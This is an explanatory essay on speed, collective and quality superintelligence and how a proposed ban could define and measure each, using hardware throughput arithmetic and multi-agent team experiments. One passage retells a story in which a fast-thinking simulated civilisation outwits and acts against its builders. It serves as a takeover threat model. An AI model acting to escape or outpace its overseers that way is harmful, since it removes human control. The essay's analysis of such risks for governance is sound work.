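# Speed, collective and quality superintelligence as targets of a ban

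## The three forms of superintelligence, and why a ban has to distinguish them

Superintelligence is intellectual performance far above the human level across most domains. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person but does not qualify because it can do nothing else, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Campaigners and treaty drafters now propose banning superintelligence, mostly because they expect people could not control it. But a machine can outperform people in more than one way, and a ban that prevents one may not prevent the others.

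The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014). His definitions, which Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) quote in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, are these:

- Speed superintelligence is a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster".
- Collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, over a wide range of fields, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".
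- Quality superintelligence is a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares the three forms to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. Speed superintelligence corresponds to baking faster and quality superintelligence to baking better, though the gap in quality Bostrom had in mind is something like the one between other animals and people. Collective superintelligence seems to correspond to baking more, but *Superintelligence 5* questions whether it should be a separate form and suggests that it may only be a means to working faster or better.

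There is some reason to suspect that speed superintelligence makes the collective form redundant. If the task is to find a fact on the internet, one person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. A group has to split the task and spend effort on communication, and it cannot finish any single piece as fast as a sped-up individual can. On this reasoning, a comparable speed superintelligence could do whatever a collective one could, at least as well, though the notes allow a possible exception for groups whose members bring different knowledge and approaches. That may justify dropping the collective form from a theory of intelligence, but it doesn't justify dropping it from a law, because a law has to act on the means, and slowing down a machine takes different measures from breaking up an organisation.

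*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as "an intellect" much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. This definition allowed for a network of computers but excluded companies and the scientific community, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one brain does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Bostrom's 2014 definition of the collective form depends only on how well the whole system performs. A statute that borrowed the 1998 wording, unlike one that borrowed the 2014 wording, would therefore leave room to argue that a huge, loosely joined organisation of AI systems is not a superintelligence.

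Some researchers avoid the distinction altogether. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, observe that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. So that they don't have to decide where an individual ends and a collective begins, they set a very high threshold. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. This definition works well enough for forecasting but is less useful to a regulator, who has to know in advance what to inspect.

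*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes further, arguing that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing because an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could achieve all three forms. If that were right, a ban on superintelligence would be a ban on AGI, and the forms would not matter. But the paper uses "AGI" for a fully general intelligence, of which human abilities are only a subset. Its argument does not apply to a human-level system, meaning an AI that performs about as well as a skilled person on most cognitive tasks. Better hardware can make such a system fast, and copying can make it numerous, but neither directly makes its thinking qualitatively better. Bostrom held, however, that each form could eventually bring about the others.

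### How developers make and run an AI system

A modern AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, the fixed plan of calculation that uses them. The biggest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. Training is the computation that sets or changes the weights. The developer repeatedly gives the model data or tasks, scores its output, and adjusts the weights to improve the score. Later rounds that refine an existing model also count as training. Inference is running the trained model without changing its weights, as happens whenever somebody asks it a question. More inference can produce better answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "inference-time scaling", in which a model uses extra computation on intermediate steps before it answers.

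Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. They state the size of a training run as a total number of FLOP, and the speed of hardware as FLOP per second. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and regulators and treaty drafters can express other hardware in "H100-equivalents". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A single H100 running at full speed would need almost 130 years to do that much computation, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

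Once training ends, the developer can load the same weights onto as many chips as it can get. Each running instance is a copy. The developer can duplicate a copy's memory state as well as its code, so a new copy can start with everything another has learned on the job. An agent is a copy that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Training costs the same whether the developer then runs one copy or a million. Running more copies increases throughput, the amount that all copies produce together, but not serial speed, which is how fast one copy thinks.

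### Three test cases

The forms will often come mixed in practice. Three hypothetical cases keep them apart, and two of the three contain nothing but human-level systems.

| | Case S (speed) | Case C (collective) | Case Q (quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking of each copy | Human-level | Human-level | Reasons in ways no expert could match |
| Speed of each copy | 50 times human | Human | Human |
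| Number of copies | Many | 100,000 agents | One |
| Organisation | Copies do not work together | One organised effort | None needed |

In Case S, each copy does a skilled person's year of work in about a week, so 2,000 copies would have the throughput of 100,000 skilled people, the same as Case C. But the two cases suit different work. For one long chain of reasoning, where every step depends on the last, a single copy from Case S would be best and the other 1,999 would add little. Case C would be better for a project that splits into thousands of connected parts. Case Q has the throughput of one person, and it matters only because of what its one copy can think of.

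Whether all three cases are superintelligence is open to dispute. Case S fits Bostrom's definition if 50 times faster counts as "much faster", but the definition gives no number. Case C has the right structure, but the definition also requires performance far beyond any existing cognitive system. Companies and armies with more than 100,000 members already exist, so the number of agents would not be enough. The agents would also have to coordinate much better than people do, or have some other advantage over them.

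Genewein and colleagues set an even higher bar: a system must match, in about one year, the work of 20,000 experts over ten years, or 200,000 person-years. Case C supplies 100,000 person-years a year, so it would need two years even if every agent were as good as an expert and none ever waited for another. A single copy from Case S would need 4,000 years. This arithmetic can't be used to judge Case Q, because more hours of ordinary thinking may not substitute for higher-quality thinking. A ban that used this bar might cover none of the three cases.

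### The choices inside a prohibition

The best-known call for a ban, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, does not say which form it means. The nonprofit launched it on 22 October 2025, and more than 71,000 people have signed it. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the public strongly supports the work and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. The accompanying text describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), lowers this to "most" cognitive tasks. Either phrase could cover a system that outperforms humans through speed, numbers or quality.

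Anyone who turns a call for a ban into a rule has to choose a regulated unit, a stage and a measure. The unit may be a model, a running system, a cluster of chips or an operator. The stage may be developing a system, deploying it or operating it after that. The measure is the quantity or ability that separates the lawful from the unlawful. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates powerful models but does not ban them, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its unit is the model, its stage is development, and its measure is training computation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares that threshold with a since-revoked American executive order and a non-statutory British code, and finds that none of the three attaches a duty to inference.

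Lawyers already disagree about whether to regulate the model, the system or the company. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model is the trained weights and architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. It describes a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, over obscene output. The court found fault with the system around the model but not with the model itself. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulation should target the company instead, because models change too quickly to be its basis.

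Which of these units is useful depends on the form of superintelligence. An inspector who examined the agents of Case C one at a time would find 100,000 human-level systems and none above the threshold, because the superhuman performance, if there is any, belongs to the whole group. Treating the operator as the unit solves that problem but does little for Case S, where the copies do not work together and might serve thousands of unconnected customers, each running only one. The natural unit there is the running copy with its hardware, since the weights are the same at any speed. For Case Q, the model is an adequate unit, provided that the ability is in the weights.

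The stage that a ban targets matters for a similar reason. Quality of thinking probably comes in large part from training, so a ban on development can stop Case Q before there is anything to contain. Cases S and C can arise when someone adds chips and coordinating software to weights that were trained lawfully years earlier, and it is far from obvious that renting more chips counts as "developing" a superintelligence. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues adds the word "deploy", which helps with a new product but may not cover an operator who scales up a service that is already running.

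Scher and colleagues address this through timing. They want to halt the advance before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, while leaving today's systems in use. If the halt comes early enough, Cases S and C never arise, because there are no human-level systems to speed up or multiply. If it comes after such systems exist, the permission to keep using existing AI leaves them available for both. Whether the agreement prevents these cases therefore depends largely on how capable the permitted models are when it takes effect.

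Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they cap computation at 10^24 FLOP per training run. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A numerical limit avoids arguments about what a qualitative phrase means, but the quantity it limits has to rise with the danger, as an explosion's yield does. Training computation tends to rise with the ability of a single model, so it is a rough guide to Case Q, but it doesn't change when an operator goes from running one copy to 100,000, or makes each copy 50 times faster.

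A cap on hardware has roughly the opposite weakness. Many fast copies or 100,000 agents would need a lot of FLOP per second, but Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that an AI held to human speed by its hardware could still be qualitatively superintelligent, so they would add limits in software. Testing ability directly looks more even-handed, but the test would still have to suit each form. An examiner would notice Case S only if the test were timed, and Case C only if all the agents took it together. To recognise Case Q, the examiner would need questions that no expert can answer and some way of checking the answers.

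## Speed: human-level systems run faster and in many copies

Case S depends on how fast each copy thinks (serial speed) and Case C on how much all the copies produce (throughput). The same chips supply both, so increasing one usually means reducing the other.

Engineers measure both in tokens per second. A token is a word or part of a word, and four tokens make roughly three English words. A language model writes its answers, and any reasoning before them, one token at a time, so the rate is a rough guide to how fast it thinks. People speak English at around 150 words a minute, or a little over 3 tokens a second. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* puts human reading speed at 10 tokens a second, though most adults read at about half that rate. If 10 is the human pace, each copy in Case S, at 50 times human speed, produces 500 tokens a second.

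### What limits serial speed

A model handles a request in two phases, as Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. First, in prefill, the chips process all the input tokens at once. Then, in decode, they produce the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. At each decode step, the chips have to fetch the model's weights from memory and then do arithmetic with them, and the fetching usually takes far longer. This imbalance has been getting worse. Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold, but their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can read data, rose only 17-fold.

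Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a simple formula for a model that fits on one chip:

time per token = the larger of *pN*/*B* and 2*Nb*/*C*

Here *N* is the number of weights, *p* is the number of bytes per weight, *B* is the memory bandwidth, and *C* is the chip's FLOP per second. The batch size, *b*, is the number of requests the chip processes together. The first quantity is the time spent fetching weights, and the second is the time spent on arithmetic.

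Take a model with 30 billion weights of two bytes each, running on one H100, which can read about 3.3 trillion bytes per second. Fetching the weights takes 18 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one request takes 0.06 milliseconds. A single copy therefore produces at most 55 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. Batching fills that idle time, because the chip can fetch the weights once and use them for every request in the batch. Up to a batch of 300, each request still gets 55 tokens a second, and throughput climbs from 55 to 16,500. Beyond 300 the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and every request slows down. (Real chips hit a limit sooner, because each request also needs some memory of its own.)

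So batching multiplies copies with little loss of speed, but it can't make any of them faster. To do that, the operator has to reduce the fetching time. One way is to shrink the weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 raises the speed limit fourfold. Another way is to split the weights across many chips, so that each has less to fetch. But then the chips have to combine their results several times in every layer of the model, and each exchange takes longer as the number of chips grows. Erdil shows that past a certain number, extra chips make the copy slower, so there is a limit even for an operator who doesn't care about cost. Epoch AI estimates that speed therefore rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so eight times the bandwidth only doubles the speed.

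In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculated both ends of the trade-off for an idealised system of 128 chips running Llama 3 405B, an open model with 405 billion weights. The system could give one user at most 776 tokens a second, or about 12,000 users 28 tokens a second each, for a total of 337,000 tokens a second. These figures assume that each copy keeps about 4,000 tokens of text in view. If each keeps 128,000 in view, as an agent on a long task might, the top speed barely changes, but the maximum total falls to 16,000 tokens a second because the chips have to store and reread the extra text.

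Moderate speed takes less hardware than the two extremes suggest. Under Davies and colleagues' equations, one system could run roughly 350 copies at 500 tokens a second each with the shorter text, and about 11 with the longer. If a human-level model were the size of Llama 3 405B, the 2,000 copies that Case S needs to match Case C would take about six of these systems with the shorter text and about 180 with the longer. They think speeds above 10,000 tokens a second will need smaller models, shorter texts or new algorithms, not only better chips.

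Some companies avoid much of the fetching problem by building the memory into the processor. Cerebras makes a chip from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of fast memory beside the computing cores. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) puts the bandwidth of this memory at thousands of times that of the memory on ordinary AI chips. But the wafer holds much less than a current Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), which carries 288 gigabytes, so a large model has to be spread over several wafers, each holding some of its layers.

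### How fast systems run in 2026

Leading models on ordinary services already write several times faster than people read. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 69 tokens a second on its fastest setting, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* reports 78 for DeepSeek's flagship model.

Specialised chips are about ten times faster again. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* reports 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. Smaller models run faster still. Gemma 4 31B reaches 3,431 tokens a second on Groq's LPX hardware, according to Hart (2026) in *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4*. Speed depends heavily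 on the hardware, since Narahari (2026), in *What Actually Determines LLM Inference Speed in 2026?*, cites a measurement of 870 tokens a second for a model of the same size on another system.

If human speed is 10 tokens a second, which is a crude measure, GPT-5.6 Sol can run at 75 times human speed, faster than Case S. This speed is already commercially available, so the model is an example of Case S if its thinking is human-level across most tasks. Cerebras (2026) states that the fast version uses the same weights, at the same precision, as the standard one, so the speedup did not require retraining.

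The operator may not need exotic chips either. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports a speed-up of up to eight times for a newer OpenAI model on Nvidia's GPUs. Customers pay extra for speed, but the premium varies. Xie and colleagues note that Anthropic charged six times the standard price for a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that was meant to be 2.5 times faster. The later Claude Fable 5.2 can run up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

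### Why a job speeds up less than the thinking in it

Most jobs include something besides thinking. Let *f* be the share of a job's original duration that goes on thinking, and *s* the factor by which thinking gets faster. The thinking now takes *f*/*s* of the original time and the rest still takes 1 − *f*, so the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With *s* = 50, a job that is 90% thinking runs about 8.5 times as fast, and one that is half thinking runs only about twice as fast. Faster thinking doesn't shorten the other 1 − *f* of the job, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − *f*).

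| Share of the job that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 50 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 91 | 100 |

Cerebras came close to a real test of the formula by comparing the same model at two speeds. The fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol finished a sample of office tasks in law, finance and engineering 5.6 times faster than the standard version, and exam questions 6.9 times faster. If token generation was 14 times faster throughout, the formula implies that it took up about 88% of the original time on the office tasks and 92% on the exam questions. Even with unlimited token speed, the office tasks could then be no more than about nine times faster than with the standard version. These shares are rough, because 14 is a maximum and Cerebras sells the hardware. But the results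 fit the formula, since both gains were below 14 times and the larger one was on exam questions, where the model spends more of its time generating tokens.

These tasks also involve very little waiting for the outside world. For a copy running at 50 times human speed, waiting an hour for a colleague's reply is like waiting two days, and a medical trial that follows patients for a year is like one that lasts 50 years. Bostrom expected the outside world to seem very slow to a speed superintelligence, and *Superintelligence 5* mentions his suggestion that it might cope partly by being tiny or by living in a virtual environment. That helps only with work that can be done at small scale or in simulation, not with work that depends on how fast cells divide or on a budget committee that meets once a month.

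This limit is not fixed, however, because *f* depends on how the job is organised. A fast thinker can spend the equivalent of months designing one experiment that replaces five, or run all five at the same time. In a modest example from OpenAI's own research, staff commonly started a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, and the company expects the faster service to allow several rounds in one working day. The formula also limits only how soon one job finishes. A copy that is waiting for a reply can work on something else, so waiting affects throughput much less than it affects when a particular vaccine or weapon is ready.

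### How many copies one cluster can run

The chips that train a model can run a great many copies of it afterwards. Producing one token takes about 2 FLOP per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training on one token takes about 6, because after each forward pass the chips have to work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as much computation again. Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* FLOP. (For models that use only some of their weights on each token, *N* counts just the active ones. DeepSeek's flagship uses 49 billion out of 1.6 trillion.)

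Dividing 6*ND* by 2*N* gives 3*D*, the number of tokens a cluster can produce in the time it spent on training. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same cluster could produce 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about 5 million a second. That is enough for roughly 500,000 copies at 10 tokens a second. The 100,000 agents of Case C would occupy a fifth of the cluster. So would 2,000 copies at the speed of Case S, if running them faster didn't reduce the cluster's total output.

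The number of copies that the training cluster can run does not depend on the model's number of weights. A larger model needs more computation per copy, but training it in the same time also takes a larger cluster. So anyone who can train a human-level system probably has the hardware to run many copies of it as soon as training ends.

This calculation assumes that the chips work as efficiently when running copies as they did in training. They may not, because training resembles prefill, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, while copies spend most of their time in decode. At 2 FLOP per weight per token, the figures from Davies and colleagues imply that their 128-chip system uses about 95% of its arithmetic capacity when it serves as many short requests as possible, but under 5% when each copy keeps 128,000 tokens in context. If training had used 40% of capacity, running at under 5% would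 reduce the number of copies from 500,000 to fewer than 60,000, which is still more than the number of people most research organisations employ.

The other assumption, that a token represents a fixed amount of work, is false. APIYI's *GPT-6 Astra launch* cites OpenAI's figure that GPT-6 Astra uses roughly 70% fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol on equivalent tasks. At that rate, a cluster running Astra would complete about three times as many tasks with the same number of tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) likewise found that Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on its coding index while using fewer tokens than any other agent on the index.

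It's also unclear how many tokens an agent needs to do a skilled person's daily work. At 10 tokens a second, a copy produces 288,000 in eight hours. If a day's work takes a million, the 500,000 copies do the work of only about 144,000 people during those hours. But copies can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as most employees do. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and it leaves out whatever the copies gain or lose by coordinating.

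### Whether speed alone can take a mind beyond human reach

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message" (2008) is probably the best-known argument that enough speed amounts to a different kind of power. In the story, a human civilisation lives in a simulation that runs far faster than the world of the beings who built it, so it has years to study each small piece of data that arrives from outside. Its scientists work out the physics of the outer world from very little evidence, and use that knowledge to act there before the builders understand what is happening. In the story's analogy to AI, people are in the builders' position, and an AI with that much time to think could learn far more from a little data than they would expect.

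Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) forecasts an economy of "ems", emulations of particular human brains running on computers. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a person, and the economy doubles every month or so. Such an em experiences one or two thousand years in a calendar year or two, and ordinary people can barely follow events, let alone direct them. This scenario doesn't require any em to have an idea that a human brain could not have had.

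Both accounts combine speed with large numbers and unusual talent, though. Yudkowsky's civilisation contains a whole planet of researchers, and its average IQ is 140 on today's scale. Most of Hanson's ems are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. The accounts are therefore better evidence that a fast civilisation would be dangerous than that one fast mind would be.

The usual objection is that a fast mediocre thinker is still mediocre. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of being a dog would add up to any human insight. The analogy is weaker for a human-level system, since human-level minds made every discovery in the history of science. But it took millions of them, with different educations and interests, and constant correction from experiments. It doesn't follow that one competent chemist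 with ten thousand years to think would rediscover modern physics.

Customers' spending gives some evidence of how far speed can substitute for ability. Xie and colleagues report that in April 2026 their own firm spent 80% of its AI budget on the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6, and that many of its engineers refused to move to the more capable Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode. They conclude that developers prefer speed to intelligence once a model is intelligent enough. But these engineers were choosing between models that could both do the work, so their choice is weak evidence about problems that only the slower, more capable model can solve.

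How much speed helps with those problems depends on whether the weaker system has any chance of solving them. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a correct answer is easy to recognise, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 5% with 50 attempts and more than 99% with 5,000. A system with enough speed or enough copies will therefore look brilliant on such problems. If the chance is zero because the necessary idea never occurs to the system, 5,000 attempts achieve no more than one. The calculation also treats the attempts as independent, which is optimistic for copies of a single model, because identical weights tend to produce the same mistakes.

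## Collective: what coordination among many agents adds

Large numbers of copies can work together on one job, as the agents of Case C do, instead of only repeating the same attempt. Whether that makes them a superintelligence depends largely on how much they gain and lose by coordinating.

### How a group outperforms its members

The most obvious gain comes from dividing the work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in 2025, describes a product in which a lead agent splits a question into parts, hands each part to a subagent and combines the answers. In Anthropic's test, this system found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, which a single agent running its searches one after another failed to do.

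Dividing the work also lets a group pool more knowledge than one member can hold. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Each subagent reads a share of the material and passes on the important parts, so the team can draw on far more text than any one agent.

Members can also specialise. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and a coordinator writes the summary. No agent has all the tools needed to produce the report alone.

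Agents can also check one another's work, which helps most when mistakes are easier to spot than to avoid. Formal mathematics is close to ideal for this, because a computer program checks every step of a proof, so an agent can safely build on a result that another agent proved. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic had published the first complete formal proof, produced by dozens of agents, in September 2026.

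Human organisations do all of this as well, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI agents can exchange information much faster than people, and that copies of one model are less likely to work against each other. A coordinator could in principle deal with every agent directly, without layers of managers.

### What coordination costs

A group of *n* members contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten agents and about 5 billion for 100,000, so the members of a large group can't all talk to each other. They need a hierarchy or a shared notice board, and both lose information. The agents in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) shared an online forum. Teams of up to ten saw the forum's whole index. Teams of 64 or 100 wrote thousands of posts, so their index listed only the newest 100 titles and any the agent had not yet read.

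Agents also duplicate work. In an early version of Anthropic's system, the lead agent gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage. One subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains.

Errors can compound when one agent builds on another's mistake. If a job passes through 20 agents that each get their part right 95% of the time, and nobody checks their work, the whole job comes out right only 36% of the time.

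Checking helps less if the checker has the same blind spots as the author, which is likely when both are copies of one model. Suppose a group averages the judgments of *N* agents, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. The average is as reliable as that of *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent judgments. With a correlation of 0.1, 10 agents count as about five, 100 count as about nine, and 100,000 count as just under ten. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small pilot whether a team faces a hard ceiling of this kind or would keep gaining independent evidence as it grew. The ceiling applies to agents who judge the same question, not to agents who each write a different part of a program.

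### How quickly the returns diminish

Economists often summarise these losses in one formula:

effective labour = *L*^*λ*

Here *L* is the number of workers and *λ* (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. Doubling the workforce doubles what it achieves if *λ* is 1 and adds nothing if *λ* is 0. A million workers count as 1,000 when *λ* is 0.5, and as about 16,000 when it is 0.7. With the same two values of *λ*, the 100,000 agents of Case C count as about 320 and 3,200.

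Human organisations suffer the same losses, so the prospects for collective superintelligence depend on whether AI agents have a higher *λ* than people. If *λ* were 0.7 for the agents and 0.5 for people, it would take 10 million people to match the 100,000 agents of Case C. If the two values were equal, those agents would only match an organisation of 100,000 equally skilled people who worked the same hours.

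Most estimates of *λ* come from studies of human research. Economists assume that the rate of discovery depends on the existing stock of knowledge and on research resources raised to the power *λ*, then fit the equation to data such as research budgets, numbers of scientists, patents and productivity. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2, with higher values in studies that measured research by labour. At 0.2, a million researchers make discoveries about 16 times as fast as one researcher with the same stock of knowledge. At 0.7, the value used in some forecasts of AI progress, they are about 16,000 times as fast.

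Part of the difficulty is that crowding looks much like a field running out of easy discoveries. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* argued that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 or more between 1800 and 2000, so adding scientists now achieves roughly nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, recalled that the first experiments on it were simple enough for many people to do, and each later one was much harder than the last. Both explanations fit the same numbers, but only crowding implies a low *λ*.

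A constant *λ* may also be wrong for very large groups, because it implies that enough workers can achieve any rate of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A project can absorb only so much labour at any moment, though better tools for dividing and recombining work can raise that limit. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than human ones, which would raise the limit considerably but not remove it. Their similarity to one another would tend to lower it. For example, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

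Trammell notes that hardly anyone has measured this limit, and suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time. *Agensh* (2026) reports roughly that kind of experiment, in which agents had six hours to reproduce a complex existing program. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, a group of 8 agents was passing 30% of the tests by the 90-minute checkpoint, a group of 32 by 60 minutes and a group of 128 by 30 minutes. Sixteen times as many agents therefore worked about three times as fast, which implies a *λ* of roughly 0.4. This estimate comes from one task with widely spaced checkpoints, so the true figure could easily be 0.3 or 0.6.

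### Experiments with teams of agents

The most careful comparison of teams with single agents, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), used small teams. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with one agent or with a team of up to four. There were four team designs. In the independent design, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the centralised design, a coordinator assigned and reviewed the work. In the decentralised design, the agents debated among themselves. The hybrid design combined a coordinator with direct messages between agents. Each team had the same total number of steps as the single agent, so its members had fewer steps each.

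| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The average change across all tasks and designs was −0.3%, but results varied with how easily the task could be divided. Financial analysis divides naturally, because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Crafting an object in the game Minecraft takes a few actions, each of which depends on the one before. The teams still divided the work, with one agent looking up the recipe and another checking the inventory, which every agent could already see. The agents' messages to each other used up steps that the team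 needed for the task.

Checking also made a difference. Errors multiplied an estimated 17-fold in the independent design and about 4-fold under a coordinator, based on the agents' working records. These figures mostly reflect extra work, since teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule is loose, as the office tasks show, and their full statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in results.

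Anthropic reported a much better result for its own system, in which a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone on an internal test of research questions. But the company did not hold computation equal. Its teams typically used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its single agents about four times as many. On a separate test of web browsing, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

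These findings are compatible. A team of agents does better than a single agent with the same total computation only on some tasks, but under a fixed deadline the team can use far more computation than one agent could. A company that pays for every token may care most about performance for a fixed amount of computation. Performance under a deadline is more relevant to a ban, because someone with 100,000 agents already has the computation and wants to know what they can achieve in a given time.

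Several experiments from 2026 used larger teams, and most found that adding agents helped less as the team grew. In *Agensh*, going from 1 agent to 128 raised the average score on five programs from about 19% to 29%. On pandoc alone, the score rose from 34% with one agent to 51% with 128 and 55% with 1,024, so the last eightfold increase added only four points. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites similar results for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic tested in teams of up to 100 on 24-hour tasks. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

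In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents in parallel beat one agent by 21% on a programming-contest problem but did no better on an AI research task. Letting agents communicate helped on some tasks, but progress still levelled off until the experimenters cleared the agents' history and let them start afresh.

There is little evidence on big teams because they are expensive to run. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* covers more than 8,000 agent runs, but only seven graded runs of a 100-agent team. On one task, a team of that size used 140 high-end chips for 12 hours.

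The most striking result came from a much larger group of agents at OpenAI, which solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that this took 88 hours. If all 10,000 ran throughout, they did about a century of continuous work in total. But it's unclear how much coordination contributed. According to *Avalon-M1*, OpenAI never tried the problem with a single agent, and its researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on and carried insights from one group to another.

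A month later, OpenAI announced 372 results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single agent, given a single prompt, produced almost every one. This fits the pattern in Kim and colleagues' data, where coordination added less as the single agent got better. It also gives some support to Naam's doubt, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), that large groups of agents will bring dramatic gains in ability. But nobody has shown that a single agent could also solve the hardest problems.

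### General ability without a general agent

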